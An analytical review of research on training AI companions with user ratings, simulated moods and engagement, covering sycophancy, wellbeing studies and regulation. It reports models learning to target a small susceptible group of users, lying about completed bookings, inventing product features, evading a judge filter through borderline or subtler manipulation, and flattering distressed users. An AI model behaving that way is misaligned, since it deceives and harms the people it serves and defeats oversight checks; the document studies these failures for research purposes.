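The objection doesn't cover the other findings. The earlier safety training didn't prevent the harm, and the model learned to pick out a group as small as 2% of users, though nobody instructed it to sort people by colour. The same kind of harm emerged in three sizes of Gemma-2, a different family of models, so it wasn't peculiar to one small model. Because the model could find such a small group, a developer who doubts that typical users resemble the simulated ones still has to ask whether a few do. Many users do resemble them in a milder way, since people in the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran gave higher ratings to a model that took their side in a quarrel.

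There is also some evidence from real raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on people's judgements can lead it to mislead those people about factual and coding questions. The raters in that study were outsiders rather than users. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit, because they reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, while a model normally has no information about the outsider who will rate it.

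Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real benefit to users in three quite different settings, all involving advice on what to buy or choose. Shapira and colleagues showed that training reduces sycophancy when raters prefer to be corrected. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that if some users rate harmful responses highly and the model can recognise those users, training on their ratings will probably teach it to harm them.

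### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Several newer systems replace users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a language model's estimate of whether the user feels better, which sounds closer to support than approval does.

The fullest example is *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent. Each simulated user has a personality, a situation, a goal for the chat and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator works out how the reply would make this person feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The chat lasts up to ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a chat that ends with the user at 85 earns 0.85 regardless of the earlier scores.

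The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such situations. On 100 new ones, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of chats ending with a full score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share ending below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost little mathematical ability. In everyday chats, which the training hadn't covered, the average rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and the test, so the gain mainly shows that the companion learned to get high scores from this simulator. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because it follows from reasoning steps that anyone can read. The term comes from mathematics, where a developer can check whether an answer is correct, but a simulated user has no feeling to check the score against.

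Training also made the model praise users more often and show more of what the researchers call deep empathy, such as picking up on an intention the user hasn't stated. It still rarely gave advice, but the simulated users responded to that advice better than before. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be partly right, but the reward arrives within ten turns, so it favours whatever works in that time, and most advice takes longer. In terms of the earlier Q and B model, understanding a user's worry is part of real support (Q). Praise could be part of Q or of empty pleasing (B), depending on whether the user deserved it, and this can't be determined from how often the model praised people.

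For some of the simulated users, the reward clearly favours agreement. In 66 of the 500 training situations, the user believes that they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to say so. A model that asked such a user to consider the other side would presumably score worse, even if the user had behaved badly. Other simulated users want help reflecting on themselves, so the training doesn't reward agreement with everybody. It does reward the model for working out which kind of user it is talking to, and models trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used the same skill to single out the 2% of users.

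The researchers found that the model wasn't raising its scores just by writing longer replies, but this doesn't rule out flattery. They also cite evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with Barrett-Lennard's questionnaire for therapists. That is a reason to trust its scores for ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained to raise those scores. The main results for the trained models also came from simulated users and model judges, so the study doesn't establish that a real person would feel better after talking to one of these models.

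Other systems build the score differently:

- *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply separately, according to whether it leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. This tells the model which reply helped, but a reward for willingness to engage could also favour replies that just keep people talking.
- One of the models in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) learns from pairs of replies. GPT-4o-mini judges the user's emotion ten times per turn, and the score for a reply adds up the averages over several turns, so a reply that stings at first can still win.
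- *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), which concerns chatbots for practical tasks and not companions, gives a reply +1, 0 or −1 for the emotion that follows it, then compares it with other possible replies to the same message. A user who is already cheerful therefore doesn't make every reply look good.

These are sensible ways of dividing credit between replies, but they don't make the simulator more accurate about how a real user would feel, or whether the user ought to feel better. For example, someone who has just decided to stop taking her medication may be very pleased to hear that it's a brave choice, even if stopping could harm her.

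### Training a model to be warm

The trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that engagement ratings favour warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. The researchers trained models to imitate warm replies instead of training them on ratings, which separates the effect of warmth from that of anything else raters might reward.

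The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself. Both an automatic measure and human ratings confirmed that the models had become warmer. The automatic measure compared how likely a model's text was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" and phrases such as "The stranger said".

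Finally, the researchers gave the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes on all four tasks, and the average increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The paper's headline increase of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

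The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Adding a user's wrong belief to a question tests for sycophancy. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it's London. Warm models already made about 7 points more errors without the wrong belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to go along with the user. The result for sadness is more worrying for AI companions, because people who want comfort from them are often sad.

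The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether warmth was responsible for the extra errors, since any further training can damage a model. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes while making the replies warmer, many would probably have remained in the cold versions, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors.

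Three other checks support the same conclusion. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The control shows that warm training caused the damage, but not which part of warmth was responsible. The instructions for the warm rewrite told GPT-4o to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, reassure users and validate their feelings. Reassurance and validation affect what a reply says as well as its tone. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone made no detectable difference to how affirming replies influenced people. This hints that validation matters more than tone here, but the two experiments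 measured different outcomes.

Factual questions also differ from companionship conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that when users asked for personal advice, the warm models affirmed them more in cases where they shouldn't have. They also acknowledge that commercial developers may use better methods that keep a model accurate as it becomes warmer. Better methods don't guarantee this. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

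### Adding safety data and filtering with a judge

A developer who wants to keep training on ratings could add other data to reduce the model's harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed in two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in therapy-like chats fell very little, but its scores on public safety tests improved. The added data therefore made the model look safer than it was, and a developer who relied on the tests could release it with more confidence.

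The likely reason is that the two kinds of data don't conflict. A model can learn from the safety data how to treat people in general and still learn from the ratings how to treat a user who wants to hear that one more drink is fine. Safety examples featuring users who rate harmful responses highly might work better, but the developer would have to know who those users are.

The second correction filters the ratings with a judge model, which reads each chat before training and vetoes harmful ones to keep the companion from learning from a thumbs up for bad advice. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tried four versions. One simply told the judge to look for harm, another gave it a list of principles, a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2, and the last used vetoed chats as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version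 was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably help.

Filtering replies with a judge failed in two ways. In the therapy-like and political chats, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through. Once the worst replies are removed, the highest-rated ones left are those closest to the judge's limit, and training on them makes the model more harmful. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. Filtering stopped the booking model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge was less likely to notice this than the lies, and users are also less likely to notice it.

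A filter for companions would often run into the second problem. It could easily block advice to steal medication, but the chat alone wouldn't show whether Nadia should stay at home on Christmas Day.

### Limiting drift and combining measures

Gao and colleagues, who weren't studying companions, found that penalising a model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping the training early. There is reason to doubt that stopping early would protect users, because Ibrahim and colleagues' models had lost accuracy after only two passes through the warm replies.

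The other reason is that developers normally measure drift as an average over all conversations. Suppose a companion changes its replies completely for 2% of users, with a KL divergence of 30 in their chats, and doesn't change for the rest. Its average divergence is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. Choosing the best of four replies for everybody would produce an average of 0.64. A limit that allowed this milder change would also allow the companion to behave entirely differently towards 2% of users. A limit on each conversation would be stricter, but it would also stop the companion from adapting to people who need something unusual.

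Combining several measures is more promising in principle, because a reply that exploits one of them may do badly on another. Its value depends on how different their errors are. Suppose the user's rating is Q + B, as in the earlier model, and the developer averages it with an outside judge's score:

| What the outside judge measures | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| Q + 0.5B (likes flattery half as much as the user) | Q + 0.75B |
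| Q (ignores flattery) | Q + 0.5B |
| Q − B (dislikes flattery as much as the user likes it) | Q |
| Q − 2B (dislikes it twice as much) | Q − 0.5B |

Only the last row matches lasting value, which was Q − 0.5B. A judge that simply ignores flattery leaves half of the user's bias in the reward. Scores from the same source help even less. The reward in *EIBench* covers both the user's distress and their willingness to engage, but one simulator supplies both scores, so a mistake about the user could raise both.

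Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree warmly and honestly, such as skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether a model trained this way can keep both qualities. Accuracy is easier to reward for a question about medicine than for one about a father's motives. Of the methods tested on therapy-like chats described here, the filter comes closest to a combined measure, because the model can learn from a chat as a success only if the chat satisfies both the user and the judge.

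### Ratings given with hindsight

The remaining correction is to collect ratings after the outcome, so that false promises don't improve them. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can improve its immediate ratings by raising users' expectations, even if the outcome is no better.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones is slow and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical. In their main test, a customer talks to a shopping assistant about three products whose features only the assistant can see, then picks one or none. In ordinary training, the rating comes immediately after this choice. In the hindsight version, a simulation first reveals something about how the purchase turned out, such as whether the television really has the resolution the customer wanted. Language models played the customers and gave the ratings in both versions.

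Unlike most studies of companions, this one measures benefit objectively. The benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy doesn't meet their requirement. If it does, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays £500 when the cheapest suitable television costs £400 gets a benefit of 0.8.

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but the benefit to customers fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and benefit. Restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses gave similar results. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, who made objectively better choices and were more satisfied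 when they used the models trained on hindsight.

This is the most encouraging result for any of the corrections, but the correction would be much harder to apply to companionship. A customer finds out at once whether a television has the right resolution. To rate the advice Nadia got, a simulator would have to predict how her father and brother would react to her absence, and how she would feel about it all in the spring.

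Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation's mistakes and so has no reason to mislead anyone. Even so, a companion could learn to give bad advice from an inaccurate simulation. If simulated fathers always call to apologise when a daughter stays away, training will reward the companion for telling daughters to stay away.

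A developer could avoid the simulation by asking Nadia in January how Christmas went. But by then the companion would have had weeks to influence her answer, for instance by telling her that her father's silence proved she was right to stay at home.

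## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

Companies that run AI companions have far more conversations to study than any trial does, and some have published what they optimised and the results. The people in these conversations were mostly talking for their own reasons, not at a researcher's request. But few of these records include a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how companions behave than of how that behaviour affects people.

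### Longer conversations as the target

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. Its developers judged it partly by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes its design as optimised for sustained engagement.

Engagement measures record what users do, such as how long they talk and whether they come back, while ratings record what users say about a conversation. Engagement data covers all users, including those who never press a feedback button, and politeness doesn't inflate it. But it is weaker evidence than a rating of whether the user was well supported. A companion that solves a user's problem in five minutes would score lower on conversation length than one she talks to for an hour, though she might have stayed because it was helping, because it kept misunderstanding her,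 or because she couldn't sleep.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained for the chatbot platform Chai, using labels taken automatically from users' behaviour instead of human ratings. The chatbot wrote sample replies, and the system discarded those with low predicted scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this filtering made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is very weak by today's standards.

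The 70% is a maximum, so typical gains were presumably smaller. Still, choosing among replies lengthened conversations a great deal, even though it is a mild form of optimisation that leaves the language model unchanged. Irvine and colleagues planned next to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. That loop resembles the one in which models trained on simulated feedback learned to single out susceptible users. Neither reported gain measures whether users felt understood or benefited from the extra time.

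### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

Ratings also caused problems in ChatGPT, a much more widely used system. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. For this update it added another, based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

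The earlier model of ratings shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal rewards real support and penalises empty pleasing (Q − B), while thumbs reward both (Q + B). If thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the combined reward is

(1 − w)(Q − B) + w(Q + B) = Q + (2w − 1)B.

Raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the reward from Q − 0.2B to Q + 0.2B, so training goes from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. OpenAI hasn't published its real reward weights, but a developer could make such a change while believing it had only made the model more responsive to feedback.

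OpenAI documents that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of the reward and that the model became more sycophantic. It is less certain that the ratings caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. Confirming the cause would require training the same update without the ratings and comparing the two models.

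There is better evidence that the checks before launch failed. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies, and their usage patterns. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The model had been trained partly on approval, and the user test also measured approval, so it could have detected a model that users disliked but not one that pleased them too much.

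In this account, OpenAI looks at usage patterns when it evaluates a finished model, but doesn't list them among the rewards used in training. The company therefore hasn't documented training ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. However, a company that prefers to launch models people use more will still push its models in that direction, though more slowly.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this would weaken the push towards warmth but not remove it.

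### Emotional reliance as a launch test

OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance when it released the GPT-4o update, but their work wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety document published with that model, describes the test, in which a language model checks whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The GPT-5.1 system card confirms that OpenAI had made this test part of its pre-release review.

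A test like this can stop a model from telling users that it is all they need, but it can't measure dependence itself. Dependence develops over weeks, and someone could come to rely on a companion whose every message was kind, sensible and within policy. To detect that, a company would have to follow users over time and ask about their lives as well as their chats.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

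Thumbs data can also show what kinds of conversation users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, without people reading the transcripts. They were looking for "situational disempowerment", in which someone forms false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what somebody values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as Claude confirming a user's theory that neighbours are plotting against them.

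The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, Claude labelled a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send word for word, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

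The researchers then turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations on which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, and compared the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations:

| What was affected | Potential for harm, moderate or severe | Signs in the transcript that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
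| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The middle column fits the theory that users tend to initially approve of replies that could harm them. The right-hand column suggests that they change their minds once they see the results, except when the harm is a false belief, which people can't recognise as false while they still hold it. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote later said, "it wasn't me".

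But the low ratings in the right-hand column are partly a result of how the classifier identified harm. It often relied on the user expressing regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how often people come to regret such conversations, or how someone who was harmed without realising it would have rated them.

The high ratings in the middle column are limited too, because they come only from users who chose to leave a rating and don't show how those users would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring Claude a crisis might be more grateful than people who bring it a spreadsheet, whatever it replies. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some conversations about relationships are far more emotional than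 others.

Training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably favour disempowering replies, but a reward model trained on broader judgements may not. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the sets grew. Given the result that Shapira and colleagues proved, this suggests that the covariance between the reward and disempowerment was close to zero on average. It could still have been positive for some prompts and negative for others, as it was for agreement with users' mistakes.

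Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. One possible explanation is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people give feedback on failed tasks less often, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

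### Sycophancy when people ask what to do

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

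Anthropic links the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But pushback alone can't explain much of the gap. If the 18% and 9% rates applied in every area, raising pushback from 15% to 21% would increase sycophancy by only about half a percentage point (6% of the 9-point difference). The company's other explanation, that Claude hears only one side of the story, seems more important. It applies to every quarrel a user describes, including Nadia's with her father.

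To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in the ways that had most often led to it. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude, rather than users, graded them against the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship conversations as Opus 4.6. The test was hard because the model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already flattered the user.

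This is encouraging because it shows that a company can reduce sycophancy in the area where ratings are most likely to encourage it. Anthropic acknowledges that many other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole reduction. Versions of Claude graded the replies both during training and when sycophancy was measured, so the test may miss any flattery that the training missed. The study doesn't report whether users liked the new replies less, which would have shown directly how much user approval differs from good guidance.

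### How companions reply to vulnerable users

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits about 47,000 messages between users and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. The researchers sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they showed, if any, and chatbots' replies into categories such as advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation and pushback. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each chatbot is to reply in each way when, for example, a user is distressed. These estimates don't show what the companies actually rewarded in training.

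When the distress came from within rather than from an outside event, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical help. Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a question. These differences may come mostly from how the conversations were collected rather than from the products. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated conversations of their choice, while GPT-4.1 talked to 110 people in a study the researchers ran, with almost no instructions.

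The change in GPT-4.1 over four weeks doesn't have this problem, because the comparison is within one chatbot. It asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over time. When the distress was internal, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. The most likely reason is its growing memory of earlier chats, or a change in what users told it. A companion's behaviour can evidently shift during a relationship without any new training, so a test on first conversations may miss how it treats a regular user.

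Fewer questions may not make for worse support. A friend who already knows about your divorce doesn't need to ask, but a chatbot that relies on last week's answers may miss what has changed since. The evidence on pushback is weaker than the evidence on questions, because the automated labels caught 80% of the questions that human coders had identified but only about a third of the replies in the combined category of pushback, boundaries and referrals.

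### A hundred models, 2023 to 2025

If companies train on ratings and ratings favour warmth, models should become warmer over time. Kirk and colleagues tested this alongside their month-long trial by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21).

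The researchers also placed these models on the scale from their trial, where 0 was the ordinary version of Llama and 1 was the warmest. Users in the trial became most attached to the version at 0.5. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, more than halfway from 0 to that point.

Training on ratings would produce this trend, but the trend doesn't show that ratings caused it. Companies may have deliberately written friendlier characters or copied popular rivals. A single language model also gave all the scores, and it may have recognised warmth more readily in the style of newer models than in that of older ones. The analysis also doesn't cover models released after 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to correct for sycophancy. It would be worth repeating the test on those models, because a model can become less sycophantic without becoming less warm.

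### Wellbeing among Character.AI users

Records of what companions say can't show how their users are doing. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in August 2026) combined a survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI with 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them donated.

Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which a user may write love scenes for a character without feeling attached to it. The figures still suggest that asking people their main reason for using the app greatly undercounts companionship.

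People who gave companionship as their main purpose for using the app scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than other users (0.48, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The difference was larger among those who used the app intensively or confided in it more. Across all users, though, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. These associations don't prove that companionship does harm or that heavy use does good.

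But people chose how to use the app, and those who were already unhappy may have been more likely to seek companionship. Suppose that a fifth of users are lonely, and that lonely people score 1.1 standard deviations lower on wellbeing whether or not they use a chatbot. If 35% of the lonely users and 6% of the others mainly want companionship, that makes 11.8% of all users, as in the survey. Lonely people then make up 59% of the companionship group but only 15% of everyone else. The companionship group would score about 0.49 standard deviations lower, almost the same gap that Zhang and colleagues found, even though the chatbot in this example affects nobody.

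The larger gap among intensive users could be a dose effect, or the loneliest people might use the app most and confide in it most. Information about people's social networks helps only a little in telling these explanations apart, since someone can have plenty of friends and still be lonely. Users with smaller networks were more likely to want companionship, but network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app together explained only about 3% of the variation in who did. The wellbeing score also includes questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so the study's finding is partly that people who came to the app for company have less of it than people who didn't.

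None of this shows that companions are harmless. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, a meta-analysis of 21 papers found links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. The month-long trials can't establish whether companions are harmless for Character.AI users, many of whom have much longer relationships with them.

### Relief and dependence in users' own words

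Interviews can reveal what a wellbeing score leaves out, including that the same relationship may both help and harm. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Participants said the relationship had made them feel better, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them how to communicate. Some had learned how they wanted to be treated and felt able to wait for a partner who would treat them that way. But participants also described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit, and said they were now less interested in dating people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

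Higher expectations could be good or bad. It is reasonable to expect a partner to listen, but every human partner will disappoint someone who expects them to be awake at any hour and never in a bad mood. Ibrahim and colleagues gave this explanation for the lower satisfaction with friends in their trial. Ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing at the time of the interviews, and people may describe a current partner more kindly than a former one.

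UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or reported damage to their work and relationships. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. For those who had become emotionally attached, building relationships with people helped most.

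The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so these posts can't show how common it is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study, has a milder form of the same problem because its search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress. It covers 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers, though nobody could check the writers' ages. Many posts still described comfort, being recognised, or rehearsing difficult conversations. Others described companions that had replaced friends or schoolwork. People felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the AI was artificial, which fits the finding that a banner saying so changes very little.

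Some of what keeps people attached comes from the app's design rather than the model's training. According to UBC, Character.AI shows people who try to delete their account a message that they will lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together". This resembles what Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call social reward hacking, since it uses a relationship to stop someone leaving, but it is an automatic pop-up that required no training on ratings. A company could retrain its model to be less clingy and still leave the message in place.

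Retraining can also hurt the users it is meant to protect. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community. Many of the posts and comments were written after OpenAI replaced its model with GPT-5 in August 2025. People found changes by the company more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public. Many wrote instructions to restore their companion's old personality or moved it to another company's system. For someone who loves a companion partly because it always agrees, a less sycophantic version may feel like a different person. Low ratings after an update could therefore reflect grief as much as a judgement of the new replies.

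### Attachment, dependence or addiction

Whether any of these users are "addicted" depends partly on the definition. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, cites work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* objects to treating attachment as a disorder. It defines reliance as handing over a task or decision, and attachment as emotional closeness. Dependence also requires impaired control or harm to the person's life. Someone who talks to a companion every evening and would miss it badly is attached, but is dependent only if they have tried to cut down and failed, or if they are losing sleep, money or friends.

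Many questionnaires don't distinguish emotional dependence on an AI from other kinds of use or attachment. Some scales adapt questions about craving and withdrawal from research on other technologies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that these may mix up people who need the AI emotionally with people who need it to finish their work. Other scales count a strong bond as dependence.

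Some researchers readily call the bond between users and AI companions an attachment, arguing that people form bonds with pets and celebrities, and that a companion can also reply. Harvard's D3 describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The comparison and the study support using the word in its everyday sense, but they don't show that the bond does what a good human attachment does, such as making someone confident enough to manage without constant reassurance.

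A companion could increase attachment without harming anyone, and a company that tried to eliminate attachment would take something from people who benefit from it. Impaired control and harm to a person's life are better warning signs than attachment, but developers would not detect them from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or from time spent on the app.

### What the law restricts

Few laws deal directly with the risks of optimising AI companions for users' ratings. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to make clear that a companion is an AI where users might be misled, to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. It doesn't prohibit designing for emotional dependence or training on users' ratings.

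China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 explicitly prohibited companies from making users' dependence a design goal. If the rules in force work the same way, they would cover a company that set out to make people dependent, but might not cover one whose companion learned to do so from ratings without anyone intending it.
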